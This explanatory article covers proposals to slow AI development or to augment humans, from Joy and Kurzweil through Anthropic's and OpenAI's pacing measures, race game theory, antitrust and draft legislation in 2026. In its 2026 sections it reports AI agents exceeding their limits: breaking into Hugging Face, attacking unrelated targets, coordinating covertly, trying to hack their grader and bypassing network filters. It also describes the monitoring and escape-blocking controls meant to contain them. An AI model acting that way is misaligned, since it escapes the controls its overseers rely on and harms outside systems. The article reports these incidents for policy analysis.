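# Slowing AI development or augmenting humans: two responses to advanced AI

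## What the two responses are and where they came from

Slowing AI development and augmenting humans are two responses to the same problem. AI systems are improving faster than people are, and faster than the laws, agencies and companies that oversee AI can adapt. A slowdown is meant to give people time to catch up, and augmentation is meant to help them catch up faster by increasing their abilities. Both ideas are decades older than today's AI systems, and much of the early thinking about both came from one small circle of technologists and philosophers.

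### How fast AI is moving

The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. METR, a research organisation that tests them, measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. It also reports that the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 on.

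That is probably a bit too fast. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' scores by up to a fifth. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success in 80% of attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported that by May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR could not tell how much longer the horizon was, because its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above that length. The tasks are also mostly self-contained software work, so a horizon of two working days does not mean that a model can do any two-day job.

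Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many different tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated) and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) give 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. A single point on this scale means little by itself, but differences between scores can be compared. The 24-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months. At the pace since then, another 24 points would take about a year and a half. Unaided humans show no similar improvement, and a programmer without AI tools needs about as long for a given task in 2026 as in 2023.

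The gap could also start to widen by itself. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build the next; it is "full" when no human takes part. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) explain in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that the early stages of such a loop can look harmless. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of fields.) Suppose that humans still have to do a share *h* of the research and that AI does the rest instantly. Research then runs 1/*h* times as fast, so its speed doubles when *h* is one half and rises a hundredfold when *h* is one hundredth. The second speed is fifty times the first, not ninety-nine times as Sotala and Yampolskiy write, but they are still right that most of the acceleration comes at the very end.

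Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. If that work took no human time, the formula would give a speed-up of about a third. But people still spend time supervising it, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author worried that states might agree to regulate AI only after a shock, a kind of AI Sputnik. Human-level AI might then arrive before the states finished negotiating a treaty.

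This speed would matter less if AI systems reliably did what people want. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The standard worry is that alignment fails in a system too capable for anyone to correct. Extra resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to seek both, even if it isn't hostile to anyone. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

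Some people, such as the physicist David Deutsch, reject the premise. Deutsch argues that human minds are already universal reasoners and that computers can at best speed up the experimental work. But speed may be enough for a machine to outperform people. A machine that thought only twice as fast as a person would have an advantage in any contest with a time limit, and it could also copy itself.

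### What counts as a slowdown

A voluntary slowdown is one that developers or societies choose even though they could go faster. A chip shortage would also slow AI, but it wouldn't count because nobody would have chosen it for safety's sake.

The mildest form is pacing, in which AI development continues at a deliberately reduced rate so that safety work can keep up. A pause stops the training or release of new models for a limited time, like the two-week stop to part of its training that OpenAI announced in August 2026. A halt is a ban on building AI beyond a stated level until someone shows that stated conditions hold. Unlike a pause, it has no set end date, and it could last decades if the condition is something like a proven method of alignment.

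The word "voluntary" is confusing because people use it both for a company's unenforceable promise and for a rule that a society chooses to bind itself by. A law or treaty is voluntary in the same way as a speed limit, which a country chooses but each driver still has to obey. The distinction matters because developers compete. The economist James Miller, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, observed that risk-taking grows with the number of developers, since each reasons that somebody else will take the risk anyway. A company that slows down alone may just give the lead to a less careful rival. A law that covers every competitor in a country prevents this within that country, but not between countries.

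A binding rule also needs a threshold for when it applies. This can be a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic operations, or a capability threshold, based on what the model can do in tests. Computation is easier to measure, but it is only a proxy for danger, and the amount needed to reach a given ability falls as training methods improve. The parties to a rule also need verification, a way to check that the others comply.

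### What counts as augmentation

Augmentation means using technology, inside or outside the body, to raise human cognitive ability. A brain-computer interface, such as the one made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, links a brain to a computer by reading the brain's signals or sending signals to it. Genetic methods affect the next generation. In embryo selection, parents or doctors use genetic scores to choose among embryos from in vitro fertilisation. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. The most ordinary method is working closely with AI tools, which doesn't alter the body. Whole-brain emulation, also called mind uploading, would go furthest by copying a particular brain into software in enough detail for the mind to run on a computer.

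Supporters of human augmentation want different things from it. Some want humans to match machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that, in principle, gains in machine ability would not be a problem if humans could improve themselves to the same level. Others hope only that somewhat smarter people could solve problems that today's researchers can't, such as alignment. This goal is more modest because it needs only one good improvement, made early enough, while matching machines would mean improving indefinitely as they do. But people who are better at solving problems are also better at building dangerous technology, so some philosophers also want moral enhancement, which is technology that gives people better motives.

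Transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits, is broader than support for augmenting humans in response to advanced AI. A person can favour augmentation purely as a safety measure without being a transhumanist.

### Joy against Kurzweil

Samuel Butler called for a war to the death against machines in the nineteenth century. The best-known modern exchange began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil say that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy came away alarmed.

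In the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are worse than nuclear weapons, mainly because their products can copy themselves, so a single mistake can multiply. They also need no rare materials or large plants, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy rejected emigration to space because it would leave most people behind, and technological shields because they would be about as dangerous as the things they guard against. He concluded that the remaining option was relinquishment, meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

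Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, together with the 1972 and 1993 conventions on biological and chemical weapons. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and still ran a large secret weapons programme, and talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, the year after the essay. Joy did see that verification would be the hard part. He wrote that it gets more difficult the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and these technologies were thoroughly commercial. He expected inspections of computer networks as well as laboratories, and strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

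Joy's premise that knowledge alone would be enough to develop dangerous technologies has so far turned out wrong for frontier AI. Training the largest models also takes data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts, full of chips that very few factories can make. This makes frontier AI easier to police than Joy feared.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's view of the dangers and had often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he objected to Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology results from miniaturisation across industry, so there is no single project to shut down. He also argued that banning a whole field would deprive sick people of treatments and push the work underground, leaving it to the least responsible practitioners. He wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular designs, such as machines that can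 copy themselves in the natural environment, while the rest of the field continued under regulation and computer-assisted police surveillance.

As evidence that this can work, Kurzweil cited computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers. But the people defending against computer viruses could survive successful attacks and learn from them. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator. They probably would, but that would not help them if the first such replicator caused the catastrophe.

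Kurzweil's answer to machines smarter than humans was to merge with them. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise his sequence as brain-computer interfaces, then tiny robots inside the brain, and finally full uploading. Even Kurzweil thought that connecting brains to computers would keep people level with AI for only another couple of decades. Joy doubted that a person downloaded into a machine would still be that person, or human in any sense that people now understand. If he is right, nobody would survive the merger, even if the technology worked perfectly.

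### De Garis and the three camps

Hugo de Garis, who built artificial neural networks in Kyoto and later at Xiamen University in China, addressed the question before either of them. In May 1989 he wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), in which he predicted brain-like computers within one or two human generations and a political struggle over them. By August 1997 members of the Extropians mailing list, an early meeting place for transhumanists, were discussing his ideas. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, described the two sides as Cosmists, who want to build machines of godlike intelligence ("artilects"), and Terrans, who oppose them.

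In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, de Garis added the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by attaching components to their brains. (Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* calls them Cyborgists.) Some Cyborgs hope this will end the quarrel by putting everyone on the same side, but de Garis expects them to make it worse. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with roughly 10⁴ connections each, and each connection signals at up to 10 bits per second, for a total of up to 10¹⁶ bits per second. He calculates that a hand-held computer storing one bit per atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits per second. If it were attached to a brain, the biological part would contribute about one part in 10²⁴ of the total. Terrans would therefore see little difference between such a person and an artilect, and would treat both as enemies.

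These hardware figures are speculative, and bits per second don't measure intelligence. De Garis's forecast of a war with billions of dead is even weaker, because it extrapolates from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. The argument about Cyborgs doesn't depend on the figures or the forecast. Anyone who opposes superintelligence because it would displace ordinary humans has to ask whether heavily augmented humans would do the same. De Garis used to ask his lecture audiences to vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk, and they usually split somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40.

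### Changing the order instead of the speed

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was more interested in the order in which technologies arrive. In a paper on threats to human survival, Bostrom (2002) thought it probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. But people can still affect when it arrives, so he proposed differential technological development: delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. With nanotechnology, this would mean having defences before anyone has offensive capabilities. According to EA Forum's *Differential progress*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

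Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to many more readers. In its version of the principle, people should pay attention to the relative speed at which different technologies develop. An explainer on the same site, *differential technological development*, quotes this version next to the older definition. Either response to AI can satisfy the principle. Slowing frontier models while alignment research continues changes the order in which technologies arrive, and so does augmentation if it produces more intelligent researchers before superintelligence arrives.

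The principle does not specify which technologies belong in which group, and sorting them is harder than it sounds. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of improving communication networks, which might expose more machines to a hostile AI or make the networks more resilient by the time one exists. AI research itself is also hard to classify. Working on it early is dangerous if nobody yet knows which designs are safe, but early hardware might also keep progress slow and gradual. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later developed the concept more fully in a preprint, since until then it had circulated mainly within a limited community.

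### Both responses on one list

Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, assess slowdown and augmentation side by side in their survey. They list regulation and merging with machines among the most promising proposals for the medium term.

Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation, though without much enthusiasm. Nobody has found a clear line between narrow and general AI, a single uncooperative state might be enough for a catastrophe, and limits in one country could encourage another to go faster. They still favor regulation because many technologies have come under international rules and they think an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They reject permanent relinquishment outright. Its advocates point to China giving up seafaring and Japan giving up firearms, but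 Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that neither lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries did abandon the pesticide DDT, but they had reasonable alternatives, which probably do not exist for AGI.

They favour uploading over other forms of augmentation, because a brain that stays partly biological is limited by the speed of its biological part. They doubt that even uploads could keep up with AI indefinitely. Their long-term hope is AI that learns human values or has a human-like architecture, so regulation and augmentation serve mainly to buy time.

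### Transhumanists who want brakes

Several of the people involved have transhumanist backgrounds, so they don't divide neatly into technophobes who want to slow AI and technophiles who want implants. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came out of the same online circles, co-founded an institute in 2000 with the original aim of building superintelligence, and he now wants AI stopped while people become smarter. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the preprint on differential technology development, once chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association. People who took superintelligence seriously because they hoped for it had a head start in thinking about how it could go wrong, though they reached different conclusions. Goertzel, who has led the World Transhumanist Association under its later name, Humanity+, considers the danger low.

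In a review of *Superintelligence*, the anarchist writer William Gillis (2018) argues that transhumanists who worry about AI have been abandoning their own position. He describes transhumanism as a middle road between keeping humanity exactly as it is and letting something alien replace it. Many minds would grow in many directions but keep enough in common to hold them together. In his view, research on controlling AI abandons this idea because it treats a mind that outgrows its makers as something to subdue. Gillis would prefer a society that shares its advances openly and imposes severe sanctions on anything that looks like a path to uncontested power. If those sanctions were applied to the companies that build frontier models, they would also slow AI development.

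## Companies that slow themselves: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

No government has imposed sanctions like the ones Gillis wanted. The companies that build frontier AI are so far the main organisations to have slowed it for safety reasons, and they took up the idea late.

### From a pause letter to a dropped pledge

In March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs refused. No major lab announced such a pause, and no government ordered one. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

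Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the request was premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, which was mostly theoretical until there were capable models to experiment on. But the signatories also wanted time to set up auditors, regulators and liability rules, and that work didn't require capable models.

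In the following years, companies made conditional promises instead of pausing. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a possible joint promise. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and a developer whose model failed would stop some of its research and tell the others, who would stop related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions. In September 2023, Anthropic committed on its own, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

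Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company loses the least by pausing when it is far ahead. The new policy no longer required a pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

### The summer of 2026

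On 28 July staff at the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that over 1,100 people had signed by that afternoon, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In the letter's central sentence, the signatories say that the world "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026). They asked governments to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*).

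The signatories were asking for tools to slow AI development, and they didn't have to agree that it was time to use them. That probably explains how so many senior people at rival companies could sign. The missing tools are still important, because a company can't safely make its own slowdown depend on its rivals' slowdown if it can't find out what they are doing.

A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. The blogger thezvi notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI had been training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company discovered this only after the attack.

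OpenAI then paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause had little effect on customers. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

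Both companies introduced new controls. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and that work pauses automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert within that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task. The company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

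Despite the controls, an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. News emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to concerns among OpenAI's own researchers.

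These stops were real, and the September one was broad. But each came after something had gone wrong, whereas pacing in the July letter's sense would require a company to slow down beforehand. OpenAI also decided for itself when the fixes were good enough.

### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei made that case on 12 September in his first pacing essay. One of his reasons was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was starting. He feared this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

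METR, which spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic, later found some support for this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. The range is wide, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The finding is also about tasks with clear instructions, which AI handles best.

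Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face attack. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That timescale is hard to judge. His claim that the problem went beyond OpenAI is easier to support, since KTVU also lists break-ins by Google's, Meta's and Anthropic's models, mostly during cybersecurity tests.

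Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

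OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier", according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes afterwards, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted commentary hostile to Amodei. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

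### What Anthropic delayed on 30 November

In the autumn, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay was the main measure of several that Amodei (2026) describes, alongside five principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the paragraph on the delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In it, Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay, and that its primary purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

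As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. It can use the model for safety, alignment and security work sooner, once it has approved the model for internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers the wait a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement.

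Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

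Anthropic continued much of its other work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes that smaller-scale research went ahead. UA.News reports a footnote in which Amodei concedes that this research will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. Anthropic held back the general release of some new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, but it had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations the same day.

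Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a lead of three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. But a company can lose half its lead without the world gaining much time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is small because research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

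In the same model, the two-week wait causes a longer delay if Anthropic keeps it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These medians come from wide distributions, and nobody has tested the model on a real slowdown. Even if the estimates are ten times too low, the pretraining delay would still be far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

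It makes more sense as a security measure. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet, and once thieves have a copy, no later promise by Anthropic can slow them down. Putting security in place before training the model is worth doing even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

### What the rivals did meanwhile

Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, so Google already knew about the trend when it released these models. In China, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index.

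OpenAI published its own essay on the same day as Amodei's and called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI had also lost several weeks of training to its safety problems. Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore both moving somewhat more slowly in the autumn, for different reasons, while Google and the Chinese labs kept releasing models.

### Why each company races

A simple game shows why racing is hard to avoid. Two companies each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3 points, because they share a safer market. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it takes the lead and gets 4, while the other gets 0.

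In a simple example, a company whose rival pauses gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the company gets 1 point by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better by one point either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by both pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Goodwill doesn't solve it, because a company that is certain of its rival's good intentions still gains by racing.

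A penalty on racing solves the problem if the penalty is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, a company whose rival pauses gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the company gets −0.5 by racing and 0 by pausing, so pausing is better in both cases. When racers might not be caught, the expected penalty must exceed 1, so if inspectors catch only half of them, the fine must be above 2.

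Amodei hopes the market can supply part of this penalty, with companies that race losing good recruits. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. This seems to work for measures that require little sacrifice, and OpenAI did promise to match the embedded evaluators. Giving up months of a lead is a much larger sacrifice, and Google's autumn releases suggest it was under little pressure to do so.

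Repetition can help too. Suppose the companies play round after round and each pauses until the other races, after which both race forever. With these payoffs, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three, because a company that cheats gains one point now but loses two in every later round. However, a company that expects recursive self-improvement to settle the race may think that this round is the last, in which case the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

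### When trust is enough

The payoffs change if racing could lead to a loss of control that harms everyone. Suppose this risk lowers each company's payoff, even that of a company that paused, by 2 points on average whenever any company races. The table gives one company's payoff in each version of the game.

| What the companies do | Basic game | Penalty of 1.5 on racing | Shared danger of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
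| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| It pauses alone | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

With the shared danger, a company does best to pause if its rival pauses, since 3 beats 2, and to race if its rival races, since −1 beats −2. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies want to pause, but each needs enough confidence that the other will, which in this example means a probability above one half. In general, if the danger subtracts *c* points, pausing is better when the chance that the rival pauses is above 1/*c*. If *c* is 4, that chance only has to be above one quarter. If *c* is below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

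The danger can exceed 1 even if the risk isn't extreme. If racing adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing control, the danger exceeds 1 when losing control means a loss of more than 5 points. Winning the race alone is worth 4 points, and most people would surely consider a catastrophe much worse than a 5-point loss.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a more detailed race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Like Miller, they conclude that more competitors mean more danger. The danger also grows with how much the teams dislike a rival winning and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a little corner-cutting could put it in front. Evidence from embedded evaluators that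 a rival is keeping its safety promises builds trust, but news of exactly how far along the rival is could make the race worse.

Amodei and Altman both talk as if they were in an assurance game, but trust is enough only if every serious competitor thinks racing is dangerous. According to Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered the September essay by telling the labs to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Companies that are already worried can use evaluators to reassure each other, but a competitor who puts the danger below 1 will race whatever the others do, unless a penalty deters it.

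### Can anyone check the delay?

The most common complaint about Anthropic's announcement is that it was good publicity. The company had gone public eleven days earlier in the largest share offering on record. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay, though they evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

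Tech Trenches also argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic decides when its safety work is finished, and apparently nobody checks whether it observes the 14-day wait. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

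There is some evidence that the delay happened. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, to protect the weights from theft, in its share prospectus of 26 October. It listed the delay among the risks to investors, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. This fits the account in the essay, although alignment seems to have been added as a reason later. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed. Transferring over a hundred people is also expensive, and many of them would notice if the delay were a sham.

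Embedded evaluators could settle such questions, but thezvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given them the full access they promised, because that access would expose trade secrets. Until they do, outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic delayed something but much less sure how much it gave up.

### Regulatory capture

A related charge is that Anthropic talks about danger to get rules that suit it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry's leading firms shape its rules to keep competitors out. Safety rules could plausibly have that effect, because testing, evaluators and mandatory waits cost a rich company roughly as much as a poor one, so they are a greater burden on a newcomer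 trying to reach the frontier.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark sincerely believe what they say. They may, but sincere people can still write rules that favour their employer. A better reply is that the laws Anthropic has supported spare small firms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place burdens mainly on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. However, Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether these exemptions protect them from compliance costs.

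The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while people are arguing about AI rules openly and much of the public distrusts the industry. But in October a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been privately promoting in Congress, and it would have overridden some state safety rules. One of Anthropic's policy staff then promised to revise that part, and in his November essay Amodei opposed broad federal pre-emption of state law. So Anthropic did lobby behind closed doors, as Tabarrok says capturing firms do, but publicity corrected it, as he would predict. The draft is the critics' best evidence, and a good reason to judge Anthropic by the text of the bills it supports rather than by its essays.

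### Antitrust law

Antitrust law might prevent companies from pausing together even if they trusted each other completely. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to postpone their next models would limit what customers can buy and when, which is close to what the law exists to prevent. Zuckerberg's word "cartel", though rude, therefore had some basis.

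In 1969 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. Companies that agreed to delay AI for safety would have a far better motive, but they could not count on a court to accept it as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger.

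The Sherman Act covers agreements, so Anthropic can delay its own model, and OpenAI can independently decide to do the same. Congress can also create exemptions, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. This is awkward for self-regulation, because the obvious private solution to the race game is a contract that penalises racing, and rivals can't safely sign one on their own.

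### Why not simply stop?

If Amodei thinks that frontier AI might lead to catastrophe, he could stop building it. Sacks has argued that someone who believes this should not run Anthropic. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, also criticized the company, saying that by continuing to build AI, it makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so.

Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely. If Anthropic stopped believing it could be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated this position with numbers. In his example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if another company does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance would fall to 60%, because other companies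 would continue.

These numbers don't account for the pressure that Anthropic's participation puts on other companies to hurry. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, its participation raises the overall chance of success from 60% to about 67%. But if the added pressure lowers that chance by more than 7 percentage points, Anthropic makes the world less safe by competing, even though it is the most careful competitor. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he doesn't estimate by how much. Any company that thinks it is more careful than all the others can use the same reasoning to justify competing, though at most one of them can be right.

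Lifland would go further than Amodei and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more pessimistic about what is feasible, but expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Meanwhile thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. There would then be no danger of authoritarian states building advanced AI first, so Amodei would have to base any objection on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely, which thezvi complains he has never properly explained.

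## A speed limit in national law

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. A national law avoids both problems by binding every developer in the country. Whether it slows development depends on the powers it gives officials, and most AI laws passed by December 2026 let officials do little more than receive reports.

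In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for stronger powers. His proposal consists of five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies. He calls it an early outline and leaves many details open. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) is mostly about critics who find the plan too weak, but it describes the plan as more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

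### What Amodei wants in the law

The first principle is risk assessment. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model each time they start to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and companies would also have to report serious incidents, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. Early assessment matters because companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, as Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, point out. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models.

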